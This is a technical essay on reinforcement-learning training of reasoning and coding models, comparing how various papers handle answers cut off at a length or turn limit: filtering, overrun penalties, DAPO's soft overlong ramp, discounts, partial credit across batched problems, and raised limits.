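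How much this matters depends on how many answers hit the limit. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics and coding problems. They began with a limit of 8K tokens. At the start of that stage, about 30% of answers ran over the limit and the average answer was a little over 5,000 tokens long. If that average counts truncated answers at their full 8K, they made up nearly half the tokens in the batch. The loss averages over tokens, as *DAPO*'s does, so scoring every overrun as a failure would have penalized nearly half the training text, regardless of how good the reasoning was.

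Filtering out cut-off rollouts can protect a long method from punishment but can't reward it. Suppose a careful method needs 9,000 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while a hasty one needs 3,000 and is right 30% of the time. Under an 8K limit with overruns scored as failures, training drives out the careful method. With filtering, the careful method never enters the loss, so it lasts only until some other part of the training disturbs it.

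When every attempt in a group overruns, the two treatments have the same effect, because equal rewards give zero advantages. They differ only in groups where some attempts finish and others don't.

### Filtering against penalizing at four limits

Liu, Yang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison, training on mathematics in four stages with limits of 8K, 16K, 24K and 32K tokens. At each stage they trained two versions from the same starting model, one with filtering and one that gave overruns a negative reward. Filtering was clearly better at 8K, but its advantage shrank at 16K and had almost gone at 24K, and at 32K the penalized version was ahead. The table shows final accuracy, in percent, for the 32K stage, with each model tested on answers of up to 32K tokens and again on answers of up to 64K.

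| Test | Filtered, 32K answers | Penalized, 32K answers | Filtered, 64K answers | Penalized, 64K answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The penalized model leads in all eight comparisons, but its leads on mathematics are small. Liu, Yang and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points with the number of samples they used, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 1 point. A lead of 1.2 or 0.6 points could be luck. The leads of about three points on the newer coding test are harder to attribute to luck, although they are based on eight samples per problem instead of 64.

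If the penalty had taught the model to give up on long reasoning that it could use when given more room, the filtered model should have overtaken it in the 64K columns. The filtered model did gain more from the extra room, 2.2 points on each AIME test against 1.6 and 1.3 for the penalized model, which is consistent with a habit of running longer, but it didn't catch up. Liu, Yang and colleagues point out that this contradicts a suggestion by DeepCoder's developers, who trained an open coding model, that filtering helps a model use longer limits at test time.

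The pattern is harder to interpret because the stages differed in more than the limit. Later stages used harder problems, with only about 2,500 questions left by the 24K stage. The 32K stage also started from a model that earlier stages had trained with filtering, so its result reflects a switch to a penalty late in training. The experiment had no run that penalized overruns from start to finish.

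During the 8K stage, the average answer shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, apparently with filtering switched on, since that was the better setting. The derivation above leaves two reasons for answers to get shorter even with filtering. With 30% of answers over the limit, a mean taken over all attempts keeps 30% of the pressure to finish. Filtering also favors the more accurate finished answers, which tend to be shorter because long answers come more often from problems or approaches that are going badly. AIME 2025 accuracy fell from 48.4% to 44.6% as answers shortened, but the shortening seems to have helped later. The model that went through the 8K stage reached 56.7% after the 16K stage, compared with 51.8% for a model that went straight to 16K.

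In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba found much the same dependence on the limit with a simpler design. They trained base and instruction-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with different maximum answer lengths. Filtering helped substantially at 8K tokens and much less at 20K, though they plot these results as curves without stating the size of the gains. Compared with unfiltered runs, filtering made answers shorter at the 8K limit and longer at the 20K limit.

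At the 8K limit, many of the truncated answers were unfinished reasoning, while at 20K more of them were repeating themselves or failing to stop. A penalty at a tight limit would therefore often punish a decent attempt unfairly, while at a generous limit it would often rightly discourage a malfunction. This explains the crossover in the Nvidia results better than the limit alone does. It also means a trainer has to read some of the truncated answers before choosing a treatment, because the truncation rate is not enough to go on.

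Some truncated rollouts still pass the checker. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe weaker models that work out the correct answer, state it, and then keep writing until they hit the limit. A checker that searches the text for an answer gives such a rollout the full reward of 1, so writing past the answer doesn't reduce the reward, whatever the trainer intended.

### Loops in a coding agent

Golubev and colleagues argued against filtering, based on their experience with coding agents, whose rollouts are long and often go wrong in repetitive ways. The agents had to fix real bugs in Python projects, and a fix earned a reward of 1 if it passed the project's tests. The starting point was the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such bugs. Supervised training on 6,548 of its own successful attempts raised the score to 20.5%. Two stages of reinforcement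 learning followed, with ten attempts per problem. The score reached 35.7% in the first stage, with a context window of 65K tokens and a cap of 40 turns, and 39.0% in the second, with 131K tokens and 80 turns.

The average number of turns and the number of rollouts that ended with a submission both grew markedly in the longer stage, as one would expect if the higher cap let agents finish work that the old cap had cut short.

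The limit alone may not explain the extra 3.3 points, because Golubev and colleagues tested the first-stage model with the shorter context and the final model with the longer one. They also changed the batch size and the size of the permitted updates, and removed problems that the model had never solved or had solved two-thirds of the time so far in training, cutting the training set from 7,249 problems to 2,028. On newer bugs from a separate benchmark, SWE-rebench, the longer stage made no clear difference. The score fell from 36.5% to 35.0% on the May set and rose from 31.2% to 31.7% on the June set.

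Golubev and colleagues warn against filtering out rollouts that fill the context window. They name the developers of DeepSWE, a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, among the other teams that mention masking these rollouts. In the Nebius runs, an agent often filled the window because it was stuck in a loop, issuing variations of the same command, as the stuck agent in the derivation does. Discarding those rollouts removes the examples of the failure, so the agent is not penalized for looping and may do it more. Golubev and colleagues give no figures for looping with and without the mask, so the claim rests on their reading of their own training runs. Their table lists DeepSWE at 42.2% on the same benchmark. It started from a stronger model, at 23.0%, so the comparison provides little evidence about masking either way, but it does show that a project that masks can produce a capable agent.

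Liu, Liu and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. When they trained the instruction-tuned model without filtering, the share of truncated answers that consisted of endless repetition rose during training. With filtering, it fell and stayed low. They conclude that filtering helps the model keep its ability to stop at the right point.

The two findings may be compatible, because Liu, Liu and colleagues divide the number of repetitive answers by the number of truncated ones. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are truncated and 6 of them are loops, a share of 60%. If filtering lets sound answers grow longer, 20 might be truncated, 8 of them loops. The share falls to 40%, although the model loops more often. Filtering did make answers longer at 20K, so this could have happened, but we would need the number of loops per hundred answers to know. The tasks also differ. A mathematics answer that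 repeats itself has usually lost the end marker, while a coding agent that repeats itself gets new output from the computer at every turn and could break out of the loop.

### Open-R1

kalomaze's essay puts the general objection most sharply: masking a behavior is "the absence of pressure", and as far as the model is concerned, "any masked situation is a situation it doesn't need to avoid." Users do not discard the answers that run too long, so a trainer who does is optimizing for a population of answers that no user will see. The essay also criticizes the documentation of verl, a widely used training library, for calling filtering and the soft overlong penalty overlapping techniques. The soft penalty changes the reward, so the model has a reason to be brief. The mask changes only which answers count. kalomaze does concede that if a trainer uses both, the penalty might shorten answers until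 the mask has nothing left to remove, but says that many public implementations leave the penalty out.

The essay's main example is Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to publicly reproduce the training behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* included both the soft overlong reward and the filter in its plan. According to the essay, the team later called filtering essential to stability, especially when the trainer reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates. They then found that "although rewards go up, the downstream evals get worse." They first suspected a mismatch between the training and test problems, but later said the cause was the batch size. With 128 problems per batch instead of 32, they wrote, the collapse went away and performance was roughly stable.

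kalomaze reads the same plots differently. On AIME 2024 the run with 32 problems per batch collapsed and the run with 64 held up, but the run with 128 seemed to be starting to fall, which is not what a batch-size explanation predicts. The essay suspects the mask. Harder problems need longer reasoning, so a filter that removes long answers removes mostly attempts at hard problems, and the model gets worse at them. kalomaze also says that there are too many confounding variables to prove it.

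The derivation shows how filtering could produce such a gap. Suppose accuracy among finished answers rises from 60% to 75% during training while the share of answers that finish falls from 90% to 65%. The reward measured on finished answers then rises by 15 points, while accuracy on all problems falls from 54% to 49%. This would account for the Open-R1 curves only if the logged reward left out the truncated answers, or if the evaluation cut answers off sooner than the training did. Comparing two runs with the same batch size, one with the mask and one without, would distinguish between the two explanations, but the essay reports no such comparison.

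### Credit for answers already finished

Scoring an overrun as a failure discards whatever the model got right before the limit, and filtering discards the whole attempt. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give credit for problems solved before the cutoff. They put three unrelated mathematics problems into one prompt and have the model solve them in order within a single limit of 8,000 tokens. The accuracy reward is the fraction of the three problems answered correctly, so a problem the model never reached counts as wrong but doesn't cancel the credit for earlier answers.

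Partial credit for completed problems is meant to keep training possible under a short limit. With one problem per rollout and a tight limit, every rollout in a group can overrun and receive zero reward, so the group contributes nothing to training. Yang, Ma and colleagues call this reward starvation. In their worked example, four attempts at the same three problems all hit the limit after completing zero, one, two and one correct answers. The rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the mean is 1/3, and the advantages are −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0. These advantages rank the attempts even though none of them finished.

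They also give a formula for how often a group carries such information. If each attempt gets c answers right with probability p_c, and a group has S independent attempts, the chance that the rewards are not all equal is 1 minus the sum of p_c^S over all values of c. If a rollout has one problem and one attempt in ten finishes it correctly, the rewards in a group of four differ 34% of the time. If a rollout has three problems and gets zero, one, two or three right with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, they differ 96% of the time. The benefit disappears if the limit is too short for even the first answer, or if every attempt completes the same number. A very long first problem can also leave no room for the other two.

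When several problems share one token limit, extra tokens lower the expected reward in steps. Suppose every solution takes 2,500 tokens and is right 60% of the time. Three solutions fit within 8,000 tokens with 500 to spare, so up to 500 extra tokens have no effect on the reward. Beyond that, the third solution no longer fits and the expected reward drops by 0.2. It drops by another 0.2 after 3,000 extra tokens and a last 0.2 after 5,500. With a hard limit on a single problem, the whole 0.6 is lost at once. Sharing the limit splits that loss into three smaller drops, and variation in solution length smooths each of them. Yang, Ma and colleagues contrast this with an explicit length penalty, which lowers the reward for every token whether or not it displaces anything.

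When problems share a token limit, tokens saved on one can go to another, so a faster method has value as long as some answers still don't fit. Under the ordinary limit in the previous section, a script that halved the length of the work gave no benefit once the cap was loose enough for the work to fit anyway. A setup step that helps with only one problem may crowd out answers to others, so its benefit has to outweigh that loss.

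Yang, Ma and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters this way. The smaller model used 174,957 tokens per training step, 82.1% fewer than the 975,464 used in ordinary training on single problems with a 32K limit. The larger model used 79.1% fewer. Over 1,000 steps, the larger model's accuracy reward rose from 0.142 to 0.509 while its rollouts shortened from 6,867 to 5,034 tokens under a fixed limit. On tests with one problem at a time, average accuracy over nine benchmarks went from 75.3% to 77.7% for the smaller model and from 68.8% to 69.7% for the larger, with answers about a quarter shorter.

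Those accuracy figures compare the trained models with the models they started from. Yang, Ma and colleagues compare compute use with the 32K runs but don't report those runs' accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether the short-window runs matched it. They also don't report the total tokens needed to reach a given accuracy. The short-window runs could save less on that measure than they do per step if they needed more steps. Some individual benchmark results improved and others got worse. The larger model, for example, fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2025.

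The method fails if the trainer also discards truncated rollouts. All four attempts in the worked example hit the limit, so the trainer would discard the whole group, including the attempt with two correct answers. Yang, Ma and colleagues warn about this and say that the loss must keep the part of a truncated rollout that earned the credit. A separate problem is that group-relative training applies the same advantage to the tokens after that part. If an attempt solves two problems and then rambles through half of the third, its advantage of +1/3 also applies to the rambling.

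The same idea could apply to coding agents whose reward counts partial progress. The T1 training described earlier rewards the share of 20 checks that pass. If a trainer runs those checks on the project when the agent hits its cap, an agent that overruns loses only the reward for checks it had yet to pass. An agent that spent its first turns on setup would then lose a few checks by overrunning, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would have given it nothing.

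## How does the soft overlong penalty work, and is it a discount?

A trainer can also start charging for length before the cut-off arrives. *DAPO* does this with the soft overlong penalty, a deduction that begins at zero some way below the generation limit and grows in a straight line up to the limit. Write M for the limit, B for the width of the charged zone and n for the length of the response in tokens. The penalty is

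0, if n ≤ M − B

(M − B − n) / B, if M − B < n ≤ M

The formula also assigns −1 to any response longer than M, but generation stops at M, so no such response exists. In the *DAPO* experiments, M was 20,480 and B was 4,096. The first 16,384 tokens, 80% of the limit, carry no penalty. Each token after that lowers the reward by 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, so a response that reaches the limit loses 1.

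The trainer adds the penalty to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer scores 1 if it ends at 16,384 tokens, 0.5 at 18,432 and 0 at 20,480. A short wrong answer scores −1, and a wrong answer at the limit scores −2.

The soft overlong penalty leaves the drop in reward at the token limit unchanged. An attempt that gives the right answer on its last permitted token scores 0, while one that needed one more token, and so never gave its answer, scores −2. A plain hard limit with these rewards produces the same 2-point drop. The penalty adds a gradual reduction before the limit, so a slow setup step can now lower the reward in two ways. It can still push the attempt past the limit, and each setup token also subtracts 1/4,096 if the response ends inside the penalized zone. If one attempt in ten ends there, the gradual reduction averages 0.000024 per setup token.

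The penalty doesn't depend on where in the response the setup happens. Suppose a model spends its first 2,000 tokens working out small cases. If the response still finishes by token 16,384, those tokens add no penalty. If the rest of the work alone would have taken the response past that point, all 2,000 add to the penalty, by 0.49 in total. A percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.02 on this scale, the same as the penalty for about 82 tokens, so the small cases would have to raise accuracy by 24 points to offset their penalty.

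### The shape against a discount

The ramp can be compared with a discount by rescaling the rewards so that a short right answer is worth 1 and a short wrong answer 0. The full ramp then subtracts 0.5, which halves the value of a right answer. A discount of γ = 0.999966 per token also halves it at 20,480 tokens. The table compares the two.

| Response length | Right answer, ramp | Right answer, discount | Wrong answer, ramp | Wrong answer, discount |
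|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,192 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,384 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| 18,432 | 0.75 | 0.54 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 20,480 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |

For a correct answer in the penalty zone, the ramp acts like a discount. Each extra token removes the same share of the reward as a γ of about 0.99988 at the start of the zone and 0.99976 at the end, which is four to seven times as steep as the discount in the table. Below 16,384 tokens the equivalent γ is exactly 1, so the penalty adds no incentive for shorter responses if a model never writes that much.

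The last two columns differ more fundamentally because a discount multiplies the reward, while the ramp subtracts from it. A discount leaves a failure worth 0 at 0 however long it took, but the ramp penalizes it as much as a success of the same length.

The penalty discourages looping because a model that loops until the limit scores lower than one that gives a wrong answer and stops. A discount on rewards of 1 and 0 can't separate the two, since both get 0.

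The soft overlong penalty can make giving up the better choice. Suppose a model has used the 16,384 tokens it can generate without penalty and would need the other 4,096 to finish. It can stop now with a wrong answer, which scores −1, or carry on and be right with probability p, for an expected score of 2p − 2 after the penalty. Carrying on is better only if p is above one half. With a discount, any chance of success is worth more than a certain failure, so an attempt with a 5% chance is still worth finishing.

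Applying a discount directly to scores of +1 and −1 would also make a slow failure outscore a quick one, because the −1 would shrink towards 0 as the response grew. Adding a constant to every reward leaves group-relative training unchanged only if the trainer adds it after discounting.

### Counting turns, with a reward of 0 or 1

The turn penalty that Golubev and colleagues gave their coding agents is the same kind of ramp. For a rollout of n turns under a cap of T turns, it is

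0, if n < 10

(10 − n) / (T − 10), if n ≥ 10

The threshold stayed at 10 turns when the cap rose from 40 to 80, so the share of permitted turns without a penalty fell from a quarter in the first stage of training to an eighth in the second. In *DAPO*, four-fifths of the permitted tokens carried no penalty.

The ramp also has a larger effect in the coding version because the underlying reward is 1 or 0. The full ramp subtracts 1 point, which is half the gap between a right and a wrong answer in *DAPO* but the entire gap in the coding version. In the first stage, an agent that fixes the bug on turn 40 scores 0, the same as one that submits a useless patch in its first few turns, and a fix on turn 25 scores 0.5. Each turn past the threshold lowers the reward by as much as a drop in success rate of 3.3 percentage points under the 40-turn cap and 1.4 points under the 80-turn cap.

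The ten-turn setup described earlier raises the success rate from 60% to 80% on work lasting 21 to 60 turns. Under an 80-turn cap, every attempt finishes with or without the setup, so a hard limit alone would leave the full 20-point gain. The soft penalty subtracts 10/70, or 14 points, which reduces the gain to 6. Training would still favor the setup, but by less than a third as much. At the steeper slope of the first stage, ten extra turns lower the reward for a finished attempt by 33 points, which is more than the 20 points the setup adds.

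The subtraction matters more on a hard task. Suppose the same ten turns double the success rate from 5% to 10%. The gain is 5 points and the penalty under the 80-turn cap is still 14, so training discourages the setup. Even with the severe discount of 0.972 per turn from the earlier example, training would encourage it, because ten turns of discounting reduce 10% to about 7.5%, which is still more than 5%. The effect of a discount depends on the ratio of the two success rates, while the effect of the ramp depends on their difference. When the model rarely succeeds, a step that doubles its success rate adds only a few points, often fewer than the ramp subtracts.

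### When every attempt succeeds

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a few extra turns count as much as a wrong answer. Suppose all ten attempts at a bug succeed under the 40-turn cap, five in 20 turns with a reward of 0.67 and five in 24 turns with a reward of 0.53. After normalization, the faster five have an advantage of +1 and the slower five have −1. A group with five quick successes and five quick failures would get the same advantages.

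In a group where every answer is correct, rewards differ only through length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies even a tiny difference. If one of sixteen correct answers runs a single token past the threshold, it gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26, ignoring the tiny constant that trainers add to avoid dividing by zero. The advantages would be the same if that answer were short but wrong. The division therefore removes the penalty's slope of 0.00024 per token and leaves only a ranking by length.

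Groups in which some attempts fail are less sensitive to the length penalty, because the gap between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation. For example, a group scored with *DAPO*'s rewards might contain two short right answers, a right answer at 18,432 tokens and a short wrong one. Their advantages are +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68, so the long right answer is still slightly favored. If it had ended at 20,480 tokens, its advantage would have been −0.30, and the update would have made a correct solution less likely.

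How often the model trains on a group ranked purely by length depends on which groups the trainer discards. *DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which keeps generating until it has a full batch of problems on which some of the sixteen answers are right and some are wrong. The rule considers only correctness, so it discards an all-correct group even if the answers differ in length and the penalty has given them different rewards. Under the full recipe, the model therefore never trains on a group ranked purely by length.

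The released code leaves this as a setting. The example configuration in verl's documentation, *Recipe* (2025), drops any group whose members all have the same accuracy, and the documentation lists reward-based metrics as alternatives. With a metric that includes the length penalty, the trainer would keep an all-correct group whenever its members' penalties differed, so the model could learn to write shorter responses even on easy problems.

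Golubev and colleagues filter by advantage instead, dropping samples whose advantage is zero after normalization. This filter keeps groups of ten successes or ten failures if their lengths differ. In a group of failures, the shorter ones get a positive advantage, so the update makes the model more likely to fail quickly on problems it can't solve. Both kinds of group must have become rarer in the second stage, after the team removed problems that the model never or usually solved.

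### What the penalty added in DAPO

*DAPO* adds its techniques one at a time to a model with 32 billion parameters and reports the effect of each on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. verl lists later runs of the last three configurations. The clip in the third row limits how much one round of updates can usefully raise a token's probability. The recipe increased this limit from 20% to 28%.

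| Techniques so far | Accuracy in the paper | Accuracy in the later runs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 30% | |
| + overlong filtering | 36% | |
| + higher clip | 38% | |
| + soft overlong penalty | 41% | 44% |
| + averaging the loss over all tokens | 42% | 50% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% | 52% |

Adding the soft penalty raised the score by 3 points, about one more problem out of the 30. Each row of the table measures a technique on top of those already added and before the later ones. When the penalty was added, the trainer still used groups in which every answer was correct, where a difference in length is the only signal. Dynamic sampling then removed those groups. So the 3 points are a poor guide to the effect of removing the penalty from the finished recipe, which the table doesn't test.

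Averaging over tokens added 1 point in the paper and 6 in the later re-runs, while dynamic sampling added 8 points in the paper and 2 in the re-runs. Part of the difference may come from hardware and software, since the 44% run used different processors and an older software image than the other two runs. Whatever the cause, the gains from these neighboring steps changed by 5 and 6 points, so a 3-point step could easily change as well.

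Overlong filtering complicates the table further. Its layout suggests that the penalty was added to a filter already in place, but verl's notes say that most experiments in the paper, including the best one, ran without filtering because the two techniques overlap. If the filter was removed when the penalty was added, the step from 38% to 41% reflects more than the added slope. Truncated answers would have gone from having no effect on the update to scoring −2, and answers just short of the limit would also have been penalized. Either change could account for the 3 points.

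### A test in which neither device helped

He, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared filtering and the soft penalty directly in *VL Norm*, a Microsoft Research paper. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They ran the full *DAPO* recipe with filtering, with the soft penalty and with neither, and found that neither device was effective. Filtering produced the longest responses, as expected when overruns aren't penalized. The soft penalty produced the shortest, and He and colleagues think this limited the model's exploration and so its accuracy.

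The experiment used a severe version of the penalty. The limit was 3,072 tokens and the penalty applied to the last 2,048, so only the first third of the budget was free of it. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the maximum penalty stayed at 1, it equaled the whole difference between them, and each token in the penalized zone lost four times as much of that difference as in *DAPO*. Such a steep penalty would be expected to produce short answers, and a gentler one might have done less damage. The experiment also covered only one small model on one kind of puzzle, and the comparison appears as training curves, without a separate score for each technique.

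Changing the weights in the update did help. The gradient (the direction in which a response would move the model's parameters) is noisier for longer responses, and its variance grows roughly in proportion to length. He and colleagues therefore weight each response by the inverse of its length, relative to the others in its group, and leave the reward unchanged. With this weighting instead of token averaging, the recipe reached an accuracy of 0.913, against 0.866 for their *DAPO* baseline after 1,000 steps, and it passed the baseline's final score by step 375. If the trouble with long answers is mostly noise, a trainer can reduce it without penalizing the model for time.

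### Charging only some answers

Some methods penalize long answers only when they are right, or only when they are wrong. GRPO-LEAD, described by He and colleagues, applies an exponential length term to right answers and leaves wrong ones unchanged. A discount on a reward of 1 or 0 has the same form. The method used to train Kimi k1.5 gives extra reward to short right answers and penalizes long wrong ones.

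*GTPO and GRPO-S* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the length penalty depend on the problem's difficulty. The paper is mainly about how to spread credit over the tokens of an answer, but it adds a length rule because the researchers had seen accuracy fall on simple tasks while the model kept failing complex ones. The trainer judges difficulty by the share of right answers in the group. If the share is high, the question counts as easy, and right answers that are long relative to the other right answers lose up to half a point. If it is low, the question counts as hard, and the trainer applies either no length penalty or the ordinary *DAPO* ramp. In between, it penalizes long right answers if most of the group is right, and long wrong answers otherwise.

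Exempting hard questions from the penalty addresses the problem in the coding example, where a fixed penalty outweighs a small but valuable gain in the success rate. Whether a question is hard depends on the current model, so a question can lose its exemption as the model improves.

The rule for easy questions has no fixed threshold. The penalty starts at the average length of the right answers or at the midpoint between the shortest and the longest, whichever is greater, and reaches its maximum at twice that length. Suppose three right answers take 1,000 tokens each and a fourth takes 1,500 because it began with 500 tokens of setup. The penalty starts at 1,250, and the fourth answer loses 0.1. If all four had done the setup, each would take 1,500 tokens and none would lose anything. The rule therefore penalizes a new habit that adds length while the habit is rare, which is when it is most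 important to find out whether it works, and stops penalizing it once every attempt shares it. The rule also applies however far the answers are from the limit. In that respect it resembles a discount more than the *DAPO* ramp does, though only on questions that the model already answers well.

Tan and colleagues' whole method scores higher than GRPO and *DAPO*, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the length rule from that of the changes to credit.

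### Short answers that were lucky

Any rule that rewards speed assumes that a short right answer is at least as good as a long one. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, tested this at Nvidia on *DAPO*'s training problems, using two reasoning models of about 30 billion parameters. They cut each rollout after 90% of its reasoning, had the model finish it again several times, and counted how often the new endings were right.

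For short right answers to hard problems, restarts that kept nine-tenths of the original reasoning were right only 74% of the time on average in the worst case. Across both models and all levels of difficulty, the shorter the original rollout was, the less its result predicted the results of the restarts. Qian and colleagues conclude that many short successes are guesses made from unfinished reasoning, and that a bonus for brevity teaches the model to guess.

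The measurements fit that reading, but they don't prove it. A model that has worked for a long time may have reached its answer well before the 90% mark and spent the rest checking it. Restarts from that mark would then almost automatically agree with the original, whether or not the reasoning was better. Qian and colleagues note something similar about their 99% cut, where the text they keep often already contains the final answer. A short rollout may reach its decisive step later relative to its length. 74% is also far above what blind guessing would achieve on a competition problem.

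If short successes are less reliable, the flat part of the *DAPO* ramp is an advantage over a discount. A lucky answer after 2,000 tokens and a sound one after 15,000 both score 1, whereas a discount would favor the lucky answer at every length. The turn-counting penalty, which starts at turn 10, would also favor the lucky answer, and it rewards an agent for submitting a patch without running the tests.

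To correct this, they replace each rollout's reward with the average result of its restarts, usually eight, which roughly doubles the compute needed to generate rollouts. When they also want shorter answers, they give a brevity bonus only to rollouts that still have a positive advantage after this correction, and they never penalize length. They tried bonuses of up to 3 points per standard deviation below the average length, three times the reward for a right answer, and no checkpoint averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. Ordinary GRPO with a length penalty went below 15,000, but with lower accuracy. They report that training with such penalties typically drifts toward short answers and low accuracy, and that they had to pick a checkpoint from early in the run. Runs with their own method were stable, but none went beyond 80 steps.

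## What changes when the limit is raised or lowered?

Changing a limit is a direct way to test whether it was hurting the model's performance. If attempts grow longer and succeed more often after the limit rises, the old limit was penalizing useful steps. If they don't, either few attempts were reaching the old limit or those that did would not have finished even under the higher one.

### A limit that every attempt hits

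*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a model on Countdown, the number puzzle that the Microsoft researchers also used, with an initial limit of 256 tokens per answer. Every answer ran past the limit, so all of them failed and the model learned nothing. Two versions later, the limit was 1,024 tokens, about 3% of answers hit it, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3. When the reward is flat, Verma advises checking whether the answers are finishing before changing the algorithm.

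A delay lowers the expected reward only by pushing attempts past the limit, so it has no effect when the limit is too tight for any attempt to finish. In the earlier example, where the work takes 21 to 60 turns and succeeds 60% of the time, a ten-turn delay lowers the expected reward by 0.15 at any limit from 30 to 60 turns, but has no effect at a limit of 20, because no attempt would finish even without the delay.

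Scoring the overruns at −1 wouldn't have helped the first Countdown run, since the rewards within each group would still have been equal. A single attempt that finishes can make them unequal, and the effect is large. If one attempt in a group of eight is right and the other seven are cut off, the correct attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. Training then makes everything in that attempt more likely, including whatever made it short.

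### Longer answers, or the same answers uncut?

Raising a limit increases the measured length of answers even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose four-fifths of a model's answers average 4,000 tokens, and the rest would run to 14,000 if an 8,000-token limit didn't cut them off. The measured average is 4,800 tokens. Under a 16,000-token limit, the same model averages 6,000. Telling this effect apart from a change in behavior requires testing the models from before and after the limit was raised under the same generous limit.

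*Think When You Need* (2025) reports answer lengths for a 7-billion-parameter model trained under two token limits. With an 8K limit, its baseline answers averaged a little over 4,000 tokens in training and about 6,000 on tests. With a 16K limit, the average was about 11,000. That is more than the smaller limit allows, so the smaller limit must have shortened many answers. The averages don't show how much of the difference came from truncation and how much from the model learning to stop sooner.

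In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon in stages. In the coding stage, answers grew longer under a 64K-token limit until between 11% and 28% of them hit it in each round. The trainer excluded these answers from the loss. After 23 rounds, the team doubled the limit to 128K and continued training from the same model.

| | Rounds 1–23, 64K limit | Later rounds, 128K limit |
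|---|---|---|
| Answers cut off | 11–28% | under 0.1% |
| Training reward | rose from 0.26 to 0.34 | reached 0.42 by round 34 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 accuracy | rose from 67.9% to 74.5% | peaked at 75.9% in round 33 |

Almost all the answers that had been discarded for hitting the 64K-token limit needed no more than 128K. Chang and colleagues conclude that raising the limit removed the truncation and that reward and test accuracy then kept rising.

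The reward climbed about twice as fast after the raise, but part of that could be because answers were no longer being cut off. A truncated coding answer usually contains no program to test, so it scores 0. If a fifth of the answers scored 0 for this reason and the average was 0.34, the finished answers succeeded 42.5% of the time. Letting the truncated answers finish and succeed at the same rate would raise the average to 0.425 without any learning. The truncated answers probably came from harder problems and would have done worse than that, and Chang and colleagues describe a climb rather than a jump, so learning probably contributed too. The test score is a better guide to how much learning contributed, and it rose by only 1.4 points after the raise. Chang and colleagues also halved the number of problems per round when they raised the limit, and they had no parallel run that stayed at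 64K.

In another case, a higher limit made almost no difference. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with limits of 32K and 64K tokens. The share of truncated answers was similar under both, so most answers that went over 32K also went over 64K. Accuracy still fell among the models with the longest answers, so the 32K limit did not cause the drop.

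In both experiments, some answers kept hitting the limit, but raising it let them finish only in the Amazon run. A trainer can tell which case applies by letting a sample of truncated answers continue to twice the limit, which takes far less compute than a new training run. If most of them finish soon after the original limit, the limit is penalizing extra steps.

Test limits can mislead in the same way. Verma tested a model that reasons before answering with a limit of 512 tokens. The reasoning used up the budget, and the checker took an intermediate number from the unfinished text as the answer, so the trained model looked broken. When Verma turned reasoning off, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and used a stricter checker, the trained model scored 90.5% and the model it was trained from scored 89.5%.

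### Truncation during training

When a trainer leaves the limit alone, the truncation rate can move in either direction, depending partly on what happens to cut-off answers.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, trained small models on mathematics with a limit of 3,072 tokens to save computing power. At the start, about a tenth of the answers hit the limit and could earn no reward for correctness, but this rate dropped quickly and stayed low. They say the limit implicitly selects against very long answers, and that a larger one might help models that rely on long reasoning. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) deliberately used a limit of 8,192 tokens to train models that can reason for 32,768. More than 45% of answers were cut off at first, and the rate was still above 10% after 200 rounds.

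The reasoning stage of Rufus-Air, which came before the coding stage, had a limit of 30,000 tokens. Truncation there instead rose from about 3% to 15–20% after some 40 rounds, as answers lengthened.

| Run | Limit in tokens | Treatment of cut-off answers | Truncated early on | Truncated later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PAEC* | 3,072 | no reward for correctness | about 10% | low |
| *Learn to Reason Efficiently* | 8,192 | no special treatment | over 45% | over 10% after 200 rounds |
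| *Rufus-Air*, reasoning stage | 30,000 | filtered out of the loss | about 3% | 15–20% after about 40 rounds |

The earlier calculation predicts this pattern, because filtering at a truncation rate of 3% keeps at most about 3% of the pressure to finish. The Amazon result also matches Alibaba's finding that filtering made answers longer under a limit of 20K tokens. Three runs with different models and tasks can't isolate the cause, but answers in the Amazon run lengthened even though its reward included a deduction for any answer longer than the shortest correct one in its group, and that deduction grew with length up to the maximum.

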